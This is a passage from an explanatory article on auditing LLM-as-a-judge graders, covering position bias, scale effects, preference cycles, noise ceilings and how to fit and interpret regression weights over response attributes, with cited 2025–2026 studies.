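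Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had the highest repeat reliability of all the judges, at 0.992, and also the strongest position bias, at 0.192. Position bias is how far the first response's share of wins is from one half when every pair appears in both orders. Leaving ties aside, 0.192 means that one position wins about 69 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. A judge can be both reliable and biased, since one that always chose the first response would give the same verdict on every repeat. These two were the only judges with a reliability above 0.95 and a bias above 0.10, and some judges had almost no bias (0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6).

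A judge can have a bias near zero and still be affected by order, if swapping the responses moves its verdict towards the first response in some pairs and towards the second in others. The flip rate includes both kinds of change, because it is the share of pairs where the verdict changes when the responses swap places. The median flip rate was 9 per cent on MT-Bench and 17 per cent on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7 per cent on MT-Bench to 38.0 per cent on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. Some flips are random, so the rate needs to be compared with how often verdicts change when the order stays the same.

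(The two measures don't fit together exactly. Without ties, the bias can be at most half the flip rate, but on MT-Bench Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 0.057 and a flip rate of 0.077. Ties, or differences between the samples, probably affect one of the figures.)

### Rating scales and their direction

An analyst can test the effect of a rating scale by changing its numbers and keeping the criteria the same. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks at temperature 0. They also had each judge score everything twice on the normal scale, so that they could subtract ordinary variation between repeats.

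This baseline changed the ranking of the judges. On SummEval, a set of article summaries, Google's Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 97.7 per cent of the time on the normal scale and gave the same score after reversal 80.8 per cent of the time, a fall of about 17 points. GPT-5.4 fell by about 4 points, from 86.2 to 81.9 per cent. Without the baseline, the two looked equally robust. Agreement fell in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and in 25 of them the fall exceeded two points and its confidence interval excluded zero.

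Six of the seven judges, all but GPT-5.4, were most sensitive to reversal when rating coherence or relevance, and least sensitive when rating whether a summary was consistent with its source, which a judge can check against the text. Analysts who use a language model to rate attributes should therefore run the same test on the attribute ratings, especially the subjective ones. Averaging the ratings from both directions is a simple remedy. It raised the correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 settings, though by at most 0.04.

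The range of a scale can matter too. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini scored identical responses on 13 numerical scales, and the researchers converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. Of the converted scores, 14.2 per cent differed by more than 10 points from the same response's score on the 0 to 5 scale. Some of the scales were unusual, such as 0.74 to 1.48, but scores also differed between ordinary ones. The average score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, was 97.4 on the 0 to 5 scale and 93.3 on the 0 to 10 scale. These differences include ordinary variation between repeats, so the scale alone doesn't explain them.

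A new scale changes the ratios between the weights only if it shifts the scores of some kinds of response more than others. An analyst can't tell from a shift in the average score whether the summary may no longer hold, so they have to fit the weights under both scales and compare them.

### Why repeats at one prompt overstate consistency

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten recent reasoning models and found that changing the prompt or rating scale mostly had small effects. The models rated the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, using four rating scales and three levels of prompt detail. Adding instructions and examples moved a judge's average rating by 0.05 points for sentiment and 0.15 for toxicity, on a scale of 1 to 7. Changing the scale moved it by an average of 0.06 points for sentiment and 0.19 for toxicity,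 but by 0.93 in the worst case. Most of the toxicity effect came from the scale of −3 to 3, probably because judges read its zero as "neutral" when it is supposed to mean halfway to the maximum.

The same models also used reference answers to judge whether 600 answers to difficult questions were correct. Changing the level of detail in the prompt altered 2.5 per cent of verdicts overall and 17.5 per cent of verdicts on 47 ambiguous items. But changing the reasoning effort, which had no statistically significant effect, altered 2.0 and 13.5 per cent respectively, so much of the apparent prompt effect may be ordinary variation. These results are somewhat reassuring for people who use judges on clear-cut tasks, but comparisons of open-ended answers are probably more like the ambiguous items.

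Repeating the grading with one fixed prompt measures only the randomness in generating the verdict, as Zhu points out. In a pilot with 20 responses, a judge gave identical totals on two runs, so its repeat reliability was 1.000. A judge that graded badly but consistently would have got the same result.

Suppose the scores under one instruction have a variance of 2.0. Differences between responses that appear under any reasonable wording account for 1.2 of this, differences that appear only under this wording account for 0.6, and noise between runs accounts for 0.2. Two runs with the same instruction would then correlate at 1.8 / 2.0, or 0.90, while two runs with different wordings of it would correlate at 1.2 / 2.0, or 0.60.

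The right ceiling depends on what the summary is meant to describe. If a company always uses this exact instruction, a summary of its grader could in principle reach 0.90. If the summary is meant to describe what the underlying model rewards under any sensible instruction, the analyst should test it on scores from a new wording, where it can't exceed 0.60. Reporting 0.90 for that broader summary would overstate how consistent the model is across wordings.

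Zhu proposes measuring how the instruction's wording affects a judge's scores by having the judge score the same responses under several paraphrases of the instruction, with the checklist unchanged. Zhu has tried this only in simulation. With three paraphrases and a simulated judge that had no noise between runs, the middle 90 per cent of reliability estimates ran from 0.67 to 0.99, so three paraphrases are too few to give a precise figure.

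### Cyclic preferences

A pairwise grader can also contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Simple arithmetic explains why a weighted sum of item-level scores, with one total per response, can't match such a cycle. If the totals are s_A, s_B and s_C, then

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0.

A cycle would need all three score differences to be positive, but they add up to zero. This holds whatever the weights, so a reward model that scores each response separately can't produce a cycle either.

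The constant b in a pairwise fit is an exception, because it is added to each of the three comparisons and so adds 3b to the total. Suppose A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A. If the score differences are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, a constant of 0.3 in favour of the first response changes them to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this source of cycles.

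Sums over attribute verdicts behave differently. The table gives made-up ratings for three responses, where a higher number is better.

| Response | Correctness | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With equal weights on the ratings, all three responses tie at 6. Now suppose the analyst records only which response is better on each attribute. A beats B on correctness and tone, B beats C on correctness and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and tone. With equal weights, each is a 2–1 win, so the overall preferences form a cycle.

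The cycle appears because a verdict discards the size of a difference. The differences in correctness from A to B, B to C and C to A are +1, +1 and −2, which add up to zero. The corresponding verdicts are +1, +1 and −1, which add up to +1. The same happens with clarity and tone.

This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with attributes in place of voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated benchmark measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters choosing between pairs of language models, and found that cycles were widespread. Cycles can also arise when a judge's verdicts come from several different orderings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may follow a coherent ordering on each occasion but switch between orderings, so that the pooled choices form a cycle. If each column in the table were the judge's ranking on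 a different run, the majority verdicts over the three runs would still be cyclic. Repeating comparisons and averaging the verdicts can therefore create cycles as well as remove them.

If an analyst records which of two responses is better on each attribute, as Cao and colleagues did for their 87 attributes, a weighted sum can match some cyclic choices, where the grader prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A sum fitted to separate ratings of each response can't match these choices, but it gives every response a definite score.

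How much this matters in practice depends on how often judges produce cycles. A judge that tossed a coin for every comparison would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cyclic. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, two OpenAI models that are now old, compare answers from sets of three language models. Each judge compared every pair twice in each order, and the team averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4.0 per cent of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength, and for 8.5 per cent when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21 and 23 per cent whatever the gap, which is little better than tossing a coin. Position bias explained only some of the inconsistency. According to *ELSPR* (2025), the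 six prompt templates that Xu and colleagues tried helped only a little.

Rates for some later models are no lower. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violations in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four older or smaller judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent of triples were cyclic, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. A low rate of cyclic triples can affect this many documents because eight summaries form 56 triples, so a rate of 2 per cent amounts to about one cycle per document.

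Gupta and Kumar call the cycles "sparse noise" in one place but deny that they are random noise in another. Their evidence against randomness is that the cycles were concentrated in a few documents, and in the worst of these 30.4 per cent of triples were cyclic. But if a document's summaries are nearly equal in quality, random choices alone would make about 25 per cent of its triples cyclic, so the concentration doesn't show that the cycles aren't random. The judges also compared each pair three times, an odd number, so the two presentation orders can't have been balanced, and position bias may have contributed to the cycles.

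At these rates, cycles do limited damage to a summary's accuracy. A sum of item-level scores must get at least one of the three choices in every cycle wrong, so its error rate is at least a third of the share of triples that are cyclic. The minimum loss of accuracy is therefore about 3 percentage points for GPT-4-Turbo, with 8.5 per cent of triples cyclic, and about 5 for Gemini-2.5, with 15.3 per cent. It would be 7 or 8 points for a judge like GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the near-randomness of such a judge's choices is a more serious problem than the cycles.

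### Running the check

A few hundred responses or pairs from the same source as the cases used for the fit are enough for a useful check. The analyst should score each one at least three times, with caching disabled and at the temperature the grader normally uses. A test at temperature 0 is weak evidence of how consistent a grader is at temperature 1. The analyst should present pairs in both orders and record the order with each verdict. Part of the sample should also be scored with five or more paraphrases of the instruction and, for ratings, with a reversed scale. For 200 pairs, two orders, five wordings and three runs come to 6,000 calls, which is few compared with the number needed to rate many attributes.

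The analyst should report consistency separately for repeats under identical conditions, swapped orders and changed wordings, because each kind of inconsistency has a different remedy. More runs reduce random noise. Using both orders corrects for an overall lean towards one position. If wording causes most of the inconsistency, the analyst can average over several wordings or restrict the summary to one exact prompt, and should say which.

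The ceiling is an estimate. With two runs on 200 responses and a reliability of 0.60, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.51 to 0.69. A weighted sum with a fit of 0.54 could therefore capture anything from 78 per cent of the predictable variance to all of it. With 50 responses the interval is about twice as wide, so there would be very little support for the claim that the sum captures 90 per cent.

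There is no agreed value below which the ceiling is too low. Zhu criticises one paper for treating a reliability under 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, because reliability depends on how varied the responses are. A more practical test is how many runs it would take to raise the ceiling. A grader with a reliability of 0.60 needs three runs per response to reach about 0.8, while one with a reliability of 0.10 needs 36. If the responses it graded were reasonably varied, the second grader's scores from single runs are mostly noise, and the analyst should report that instead of fitting weights. The analyst should also avoid fitting weights if the purpose is to describe the model in general and scores under different wordings hardly correlate, because the weights would describe only the wordings tested.

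## Fitting the weights and reading them

Once the analyst has a table of attribute ratings and the grader's scores or choices, standard software can fit the weights in seconds. Most mistakes come afterwards, when people interpret the weights.

### The fitting procedure

For a grader that gives ratings, the usual method is least squares. It picks the constant b and the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (scoreᵢ − b − w₁xᵢ₁ − … − wₖxᵢₖ)²,

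which is the squared gap between the grader's score and the weighted sum, added up over all responses i.

Least squares can recover a scoring rule that is a sum. *Autorubric* (2026) describes exam scores from human teaching assistants, who had marked each criterion true or false on four questions. The data didn't include the points for each criterion, so the researchers regressed the scores on the criteria. The fitted weights clustered around 1 and 2, as the rubric's design implied, and R-squared was at least 0.985 on three of the questions. On the fourth it was 0.542, partly because 13 students had full marks with every criterion marked false. The assistants had graded those answers as a whole, so no set of points per criterion could explain those scores.

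For a grader that makes choices, the usual method is logistic regression. It picks the weights that make the grader's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising

−Σᵢ log P(the choice the grader made on pair i),

where P comes from the pairwise formula σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ). Plain logistic regression has no place for ties, so the analyst has to drop them or use a model with three outcomes, and should report which.

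Both methods become unstable when two attributes are near-duplicates. If depth and level of detail almost always rise together by the same amount, weights of 5 and −4.5 predict nearly the same scores as weights of 0.25 and 0.25, and noise in the data determines which pair the fit produces. Regularisation reduces this instability by adding a penalty for large weights. The L2 penalty is λ(w₁² + … + wₖ²), where λ sets its strength. The squares add up to 45.25 for the first pair and 0.125 for the second, so the penalised fit favours the second. The L1 penalty uses absolute values instead of squares and sets many weights to exactly zero. It often keeps one of two near-duplicates and drops the other more or less arbitrarily, so a zero from an L1 fit doesn't show that the attribute has no effect on the grader's scores.

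Analysts usually choose the penalty strength, λ, by cross-validation. They fit the weights on some prompts, test them on the others, and keep the λ that predicts best. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero, but its effect depends on the attribute's units. Length measured in words needs only a tiny weight, which is almost unpenalised, while length measured in thousands of words needs a weight 1,000 times as large. Analysts can avoid this problem by first putting all attributes on a common scale, normally by subtracting each attribute's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each weight then gives the change in score per standard deviation of its attribute.

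Each weight also needs an interval. The standard formulas treat every row of the table as new information, which is wrong if the grader scored one response five times or if ten responses answer the same prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a correction from survey sampling called the design effect:

1 + c(m − 1),

where m is the average number of rows in a group and c is the correlation between rows in the same group. Suppose a grader scores 500 responses five times each, and the weighted sum's errors on the same response correlate at 0.6 between runs. The design effect is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4, so the 2,500 scores are worth about 735 independent ones, and the ordinary intervals should be 1.8 times as wide. (The correction is smaller for different responses to one prompt, because their attributes also differ.) According to *evalci* (2026), a software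 library for comparing evaluations, standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the naive ones.

A simple way to get reliable intervals is to resample whole prompts. The analyst draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all of each prompt's responses and runs, refits the weights, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each weight's interval is the middle 95 per cent of its results. The prompt is still the right unit to resample with pairwise data, because one response may appear in several pairs. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against standard intervals with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. If there are only 20 prompts, collecting more responses to them won't solve this problem.

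### What one coefficient means

A weight of 0.6 on correctness means that, among responses with the same ratings on every other attribute in the sum, those rated one point higher for correctness score 0.6 points higher on average. This compares different responses, rather than the same response before and after someone made it more correct.

A logistic weight is a change in the log-odds of winning, so its effect on the win rate depends on the rest of the sum. In a fit by Cao and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B had a weight of 0.52 on instruction adherence, where +1 means that response A follows instructions better and −1 means that B does. If the rest of the sum is zero, A wins σ(0.52), or 63 per cent of the time, when it follows instructions better, and 37 per cent when B does. If the other attributes already give A a 95 per cent chance of winning, following instructions better raises that only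 to 97 per cent.

A weight describes how the predicted score changes with one attribute when the others are held fixed, so its sign can differ from that of the attribute's correlation with the score. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) used language models' ratings of student work to predict instructors' grades. DeepSeek's ratings for terminology and clarity correlated at 0.65 with the grades but had a statistically significant weight of −0.12 in the regression. That weight compares pieces of work that DeepSeek rated equally for coverage and for reasoning, so it doesn't show that instructors marked students down for good terminology. Such pieces differed little in their terminology and clarity ratings, because correlations between the rated dimensions ran from 0.82 to 0.99.

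The variance inflation factor measures this overlap by dividing a weight's variance by what it would be if the attributes were uncorrelated. For Qwen's coverage ratings the factor was 44.6, well above the conventional limit of 5. The interval on that weight was therefore about 6.7 times as wide as it would have been without the overlap.

People also like to rank attributes by weight, but raw weights don't allow this because they change with the units, even when the grader stays the same. The made-up grader at the start had weights of 0.6 per point of correctness and 0.1 per hundred words. If we measure length in thousands of words instead, its weight becomes 1.0, which is higher than the weight for correctness.

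Putting attributes on the same scale doesn't settle their ranking either. In the study by Cao and colleagues, all attributes run from −1 to +1, and harmfulness had the largest average weight. But judges rarely found a consistent difference in harmfulness between two responses. The table therefore shows each weight multiplied by the attribute's approximate standard deviation. If A and B have more of the attribute equally often, this is the square root of the share of pairs with a consistent difference. The weights are averages over 19 judges, with each judge's weights first divided by their average size.

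| Attribute | Average weight | Pairs with a consistent difference | Weight per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | −5.71 | 12.9% | −2.1 |
| Final-answer correctness | 4.29 | 37.0% | 2.6 |
| Strategy quality | 3.20 | 58.1% | 2.4 |

When two responses differ in harmfulness, that difference influences the verdict most, but correctness explains more of the variation in verdicts across the dataset. Anyone reporting the weights should state which of these they mean by "important".

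Raw weights can't safely be compared between judges either. The largest positive weight was 0.21 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and 0.52 for Gemma-4-31B. DeepSeek's weights are smaller because the attributes predict its verdicts less well, which doesn't mean that instruction-following or correctness makes up a smaller share of its decision. Cao and colleagues therefore divided each judge's weights by their average size before comparing judges.

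A linear model can rank attributes wrongly even when they are uncorrelated and perfectly rated. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that such a model can rank one attribute above another when the evaluator treats the two identically, and can also reverse a real difference. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a response that is both accurate and clear, and 0 to all others. Half the responses are accurate and 80 per cent are clear, independently of each other. Accuracy changes the score only when the response is clear, so its fitted weight is 0.8. Clarity gets a weight of 0.5 because it changes the score only for the half of responses that are accurate. The grader treats the two attributes identically, so the gap between the weights comes entirely from how common each attribute is among the responses.

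### A weight for an attribute the grader ignores

The grader's own assessments of each attribute are hidden. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) models a judge's score as an increasing function of a weighted sum of such assessments, but it does not claim to have identified the weights, because that would require edits that change one criterion at a time. An analyst who fits weights uses outside ratings in place of the hidden assessments, and those ratings contain errors. The errors make the weights less precise and can also produce a statistically significant weight for an attribute that has no influence on the score.

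Suppose a grader scores true correctness and nothing else. True correctness, length and the score each have a variance of 1, and length correlates at 0.6 with true correctness, because longer responses in this dataset tend to be more accurate. The analyst has a measured correctness rating with a reliability of 0.7. It equals true correctness plus random error, so its variance is 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. Least squares picks the weights for which the weighted sum has the same covariance with each attribute as the score has. This gives two equations:

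1.43 w_correctness + 0.6 w_length = 1

0.6 w_correctness + w_length = 0.6

Solving gives weights of about 0.60 for measured correctness and 0.24 for length. A reader would conclude from these weights that the grader rewards long answers.

This happens because controlling for the correctness rating doesn't fully hold correctness fixed. If a long response and a short one have the same correctness rating, the long one's rating is more likely to be too low and the short one's too high, because longer responses are usually more correct. The long response is therefore probably more correct, so the grader gives it a higher score. Length acts as a second measure of correctness, as clarity did in the halo example.

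The size of the false weight depends on the reliability of the correctness rating.

| Reliability of the correctness rating | Weight on measured correctness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

At a reliability of 0.5, length looks nearly as important as correctness. In a simulation in *statistical control*, only variable A influenced the outcome, but the regression gave more weight to a measure of B (0.44) than to a noisy measure of A (0.35).

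Testing on new responses won't expose the mistake, because length does improve the prediction. At a reliability of 0.7, correctness alone gives an R-squared of 0.70, and adding length raises it to 0.74. A larger sample makes matters worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong weight, 0.24. With 100 responses the false weight is about four standard errors from zero, and with 1,000 it is about 13.

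Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed how common this problem must be in social science. In their example, summer heat increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. The link between sales and deaths disappeared when they controlled for the recorded temperature, but when they instead used people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4, they found a false link in 92 per cent of 10,000 simulations. The false-positive rate was often highest at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. The correlation of 0.418 between LLM judges and people on task quality, reported earlier, suggests that the reliability of some attribute ratings in grader studies may fall in that range.

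In a regression with several attributes, random measurement error in one attribute's ratings changes the weights on the others, and *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* explains that the change can be in either direction. With one attribute, random error can only weaken the relationship. Many researchers believe this is true in general, which *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists among common misperceptions. If the grader in the example really deducted 0.24 for each unit of length, the false bonus would cancel the deduction, the fitted weight would be zero, and an auditor would wrongly report that length makes no difference.

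The analyst can correct the weights if they know how noisy the ratings are. In the example, 0.43 of the 1.43 in the first equation is error variance. Replacing 1.43 with 1 and solving again gives the true weights, 1 for correctness and 0 for length. To estimate the error variance, the analyst needs a second correctness rating for at least some of the responses. *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) describes several ways to use it. Regression calibration, for example, replaces each noisy rating with the best estimate of the true value given the rating and the other attributes, and then fits the weights using those estimates. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the rating error and the weights together.

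Averaging two correctness ratings is simpler, but it only raises the reliability from 0.70 to 0.82 and still leaves length with a weight of 0.15. All these methods assume that the errors in the two ratings are independent, which is doubtful when the same model, or a similar one, supplies both. If shared mistakes made the reliability look like 0.9 when it was 0.7, the corrected weight on length would still be 0.19. Having people check a sample, or using answers that a program can verify, gives a better second measurement.

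### How much the weights differ between judges

JudgeProfile (Cao and colleagues, September 2026) applied logistic regression to 21 judges, 87 attributes and 50,013 response pairs from 17 public sources. Each attribute was coded as +1 or −1 if the judge's rating held when the responses were swapped, and as 0 otherwise. The outcome was the judge's own overall verdict, without ties. The fits used an L2 penalty. The main comparisons of weights left out the two small models that usually chose the second response.

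The weighted sums predicted about 82 per cent of the remaining 19 judges' verdicts on average, from 72 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B to 87 per cent for Gemma-4-31B. (The paper describes the average of 0.822 as cross-validated in one place and in-sample in another, but the difference is negligible because the individual cross-validated figures average 0.821.) Each judge gave its overall verdict only once per pair, so we have no noise ceiling to compare these figures with. Predicting 82 per cent of verdicts could be close to the best possible if a judge is inconsistent, but would leave a lot unexplained if it is very consistent.

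To test whether the weights were stable, the researchers fitted them separately on each half of the data and correlated the two sets of 87 weights. The correlations ranged from 0.837 to 0.973. Weights from half the data are noisier than weights from all of it, so the researchers used the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), to estimate the reliability of the full-data weights. These estimates ranged from 0.911 to 0.986.

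The average correlation between two different judges' weights was 0.609. Some of the difference between judges must be estimation noise. To measure how much, the researchers gave all 19 judges the same underlying weights, generated verdicts from each judge's own attribute ratings, and fitted the weights again. Over 20 such simulations, the refitted weights had an average correlation of 0.944, so estimation noise explains only a small part of the gap between 0.609 and 1. The spread in the judges' actual weights also exceeded the 95th percentile of the simulations on 85 of the 87 attributes, all except depth and friendliness.

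Judges might still get different weights because they rate attributes differently. The fits to a shared set of ratings, mentioned earlier, test this by using the majority view of the 19 judges as the rating for each attribute. Even then, the weights differed, with an average correlation of 0.575.

This is good evidence that the judges behave differently and that the fitted weights pick up the difference reliably, but weaker evidence that the weights are the judges' real priorities. A false weight like the 0.24 on length would appear in both halves of a large dataset, so high split-half reliability can't rule one out. The simulations of identical preferences can't either, because they treat the recorded ratings as exact. The judges also differed a lot in how consistent their ratings were, and two judges with the same priorities but different amounts of error in their ratings would get different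 weights. Shared ratings reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the majority view may be close to one judge's assessments and far from another's.

Some weights changed considerably with the source of the ratings. The average weight on harmfulness went from −5.71 with each judge's own ratings to −2.54 with the shared ones, and the weight on calibration rose from 1.92 to 3.26. Accuracy was only 0.002 lower with the shared ratings, which is too small a difference to favour either version.

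When Cao and colleagues replaced a judge's attribute weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, average accuracy fell from 0.822 to 0.799. When they kept the judge's weights and replaced its attribute ratings instead, accuracy fell to 0.739. They point out that the swaps differ in size, since the first changes 87 numbers in total and the second changes 87 ratings for every pair, so the larger drop doesn't prove that ratings matter more than weights. As the small loss from the weight swap suggests, sets of weights that look quite different can predict similar verdicts when attributes overlap, so a striking contrast between two judges' tables may affect only a few choices.

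### Do judges disagree about attributes or about priorities?

Cao and colleagues interpret their results to mean that judges mostly agree on how two responses differ but disagree on which differences matter. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9 per cent when they chose the same winner. For one pair of answers about home workouts, the judges split 8 to 11 on the winner, but all 19 rated the same answer as more specific.

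A filter accounts for part of this agreement. The 85.9 per cent covers only comparisons where both judges gave a definite answer that survived swapping the responses, which is 22 per cent of the possible comparisons. The overall verdicts didn't have to pass such a test. The researchers checked the effect of the filter by using only the first reading of each attribute:

| | Agreement on the winner | Agreement on attributes |
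|---|---|---|
| Attribute readings consistent in both orders | 77.1% | 90.7% |
| Single attribute readings | 76.7% | 76.5% |

With single readings, judges still agree on most attribute comparisons, but no more often than they agree on the winner. The filter removes random and order-dependent answers, which should raise agreement, but it also removes close cases, where judges are most likely to disagree. The comparison would have been fairer if judges had also given every overall verdict in both orders.

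Judges also agreed less on some attributes with large weights. Across all 21 judges, when judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more often factually accurate in only 64.2 per cent of usable comparisons, and on final-answer correctness in 66.0 per cent. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent. Harmfulness was an exception, at 91.5 per cent. Judges may therefore often disagree about the winner because they disagree about which answer is correct, rather than about how much correctness should count.

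A stricter analysis kept only cases where two judges agreed on every attribute that both had rated consistently, with at least 20 such attributes. The judges still chose different winners 14.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.8 per cent when they conflicted on at least one attribute. Different priorities would produce this result, but the judges could also have differed on the remaining attributes, up to 67 of them, which one or both didn't rate consistently. They could also have differed on how much more of an attribute one response had, since the ratings record only which response had more. As the required number of agreed attributes rose from 5 to 40, disagreement about the winner fell from 20.8 to 7.5 per cent, although the set of cases changed too.

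Random variation in the verdicts could also account for much of the 14.5 per cent. Two judges with identical priorities would disagree on 14.7 per cent of pairs if each departed from those priorities at random 8 per cent of the time. Because no judge assessed the same pair twice, the study can't separate random variation from a real difference in priorities.

### Stability from one dataset to another

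The high reliabilities came from pooling all 17 sources, which gave about 575 pairs per weight. When Cao and colleagues fitted the weights within single datasets, split-half reliability was below 0.6 for 14 of the 17. The lowest values were 0.193 for IF-RewardBench and 0.225 for JudgeBench, which have 807 and 617 pairs. With 87 weights to fit, JudgeBench has about seven pairs per weight, so it isn't surprising that another sample gives different weights.

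More pairs didn't always help. Three datasets had 4,000 pairs each, but their figures were 0.384 for web-based answers, 0.395 for summaries and 0.780 for MT-Bench. The summaries gave judges fewer consistent attribute differences, which probably explains some of the gap. An analyst with a few hundred pairs from one source should combine attributes into a handful of groups before fitting, or report only the total weight of each group.

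The features that predict a good response can also change between datasets. The more verbose response matched the reference label 79 per cent of the time in Nectar, a dataset with AI-generated preferences, and 27 per cent in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark partly based on correctness. These figures describe associations with the datasets' own labels, not any judge's weights, but a judge's weights can also vary between datasets. A weight fitted to pooled data is an average over sources, so an analyst who plans to apply it to one kind of task should check it on that task.

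### Weights that describe a target

Regression weights summarise the judgements used as the outcome, which may be the grader's verdicts or human preferences. Weights fitted to human preferences summarise those preferences, even when the grader rated all the attributes.

The clearest example is the reweighting experiment described earlier, in which Cao and colleagues recombined each judge's attribute ratings to match reference labels. They used three-quarters of the pairs to fit 87 new weights to each dataset's labels, which came from people, AI systems or benchmark answers. On the remaining pairs, average agreement with the labels rose by 5.49 points. The new weights show how to combine a judge's ratings to match these labels. They don't show how the judge combined them, and the improvement suggests that it did so differently. The same limitation applies to the negative weight on terminology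 in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, which was fitted to the instructors' grades.

A good part of the gain came from RM-Bench, where agreement rose from 65.05 to 94.44 per cent. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points. Every pair taken from it contained a plain correct response and a more elaborate incorrect one, so the regression could do well by giving negative weights to length and formatting, and those weights reflect how the researchers selected the pairs.

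On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, reweighting lowered average agreement by 2.35 points. Kimi-K3, the strongest judge there, fell from 93.5 to 80.5 per cent. The 87 comparisons of style and quality may not capture what a judge learns by working out the right answer, and 463 training pairs were few for fitting so many weights.

Reweighting needs little data compared with fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the model itself. With 256 labels from each source, reweighting produced higher agreement with the labels than fine-tuning did on all four judges tested. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. Another experiment put the six attributes with the largest weights into the judge's prompt as a rubric. For Qwen3.5-4B, this raised agreement with the human labels from 63.79 to 66.83 per cent, but the weights fitted to its new verdicts were less similar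 to the human target weights than before.

Cao and colleagues say they chose a linear model for simplicity and that judges may not combine attributes linearly. A judge might give correctness more weight on a mathematics question than on a request for a poem, or care about detail only when the answer is right. A single set of weights for each source can't represent this. They suggest this limitation as one possible reason fine-tuning did better when it had all the labels.

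## Testing how well the weighted sum predicts scores

A single set of weights may be too simple for the grader it describes. To find out how much accuracy is lost, the analyst has to compare the sum's predictions with scores that weren't used to fit the weights. To judge the resulting R-squared, the analyst also needs the noise ceiling and the R-squared of a simpler rule, since 0.55 is unimpressive if response length alone gives 0.50.

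### Held-out fit and simple baselines

Least squares fits patterns even in pure noise. If none of k attributes has anything to do with the scores of n responses, the expected R-squared on the responses used to fit the weights is k / (n − 1). For 87 attributes and 200 responses, that is 0.44. On new responses, the same weights would have an R-squared of about −0.8, much worse than predicting the average score every time.

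The first test is to fit the weights on some prompts and calculate R-squared from the errors on the others. The analyst must choose the attributes and the penalty strength before using the test prompts. Cao and colleagues followed this rule by using only the training labels to pick six attributes for each judge and source. An R-squared calculated from the errors is better than a squared correlation, which ignores constant errors. For example, predictions that are all two points too high can still correlate perfectly with the scores.

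A positive result shows that the sum helps somewhat to predict the grader's judgements of new responses to similar prompts, but a much simpler rule might predict them just as well. If a grader picks the longer response in 70 per cent of pairs, a sum with 72 per cent accuracy is very little better than always predicting the longer response. For ratings, a useful baseline is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, because some prompts get high scores whatever the response. A sum can predict ratings well by reflecting the kind of prompt, without capturing what separates a good response from a bad one.

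Another baseline gives every standardised attribute a weight of the same size, with the sign the analyst expected beforehand. If this baseline predicts as well as the fitted weights, the prediction test provides no support for the differences between those weights.

Kumar and Ahuja gradually replaced the concepts in explanations of image classifiers with random ones, which should make the explanations less faithful. Earlier measures of faithfulness that used complicated surrogates did not show the expected decline. An analyst can run a similar check on a grader by shuffling the attribute ratings among the responses and repeating the whole procedure. The held-out R-squared should fall to zero or below. If it doesn't, information has probably leaked between the training and test sets.

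### The noise ceiling and a flexible model

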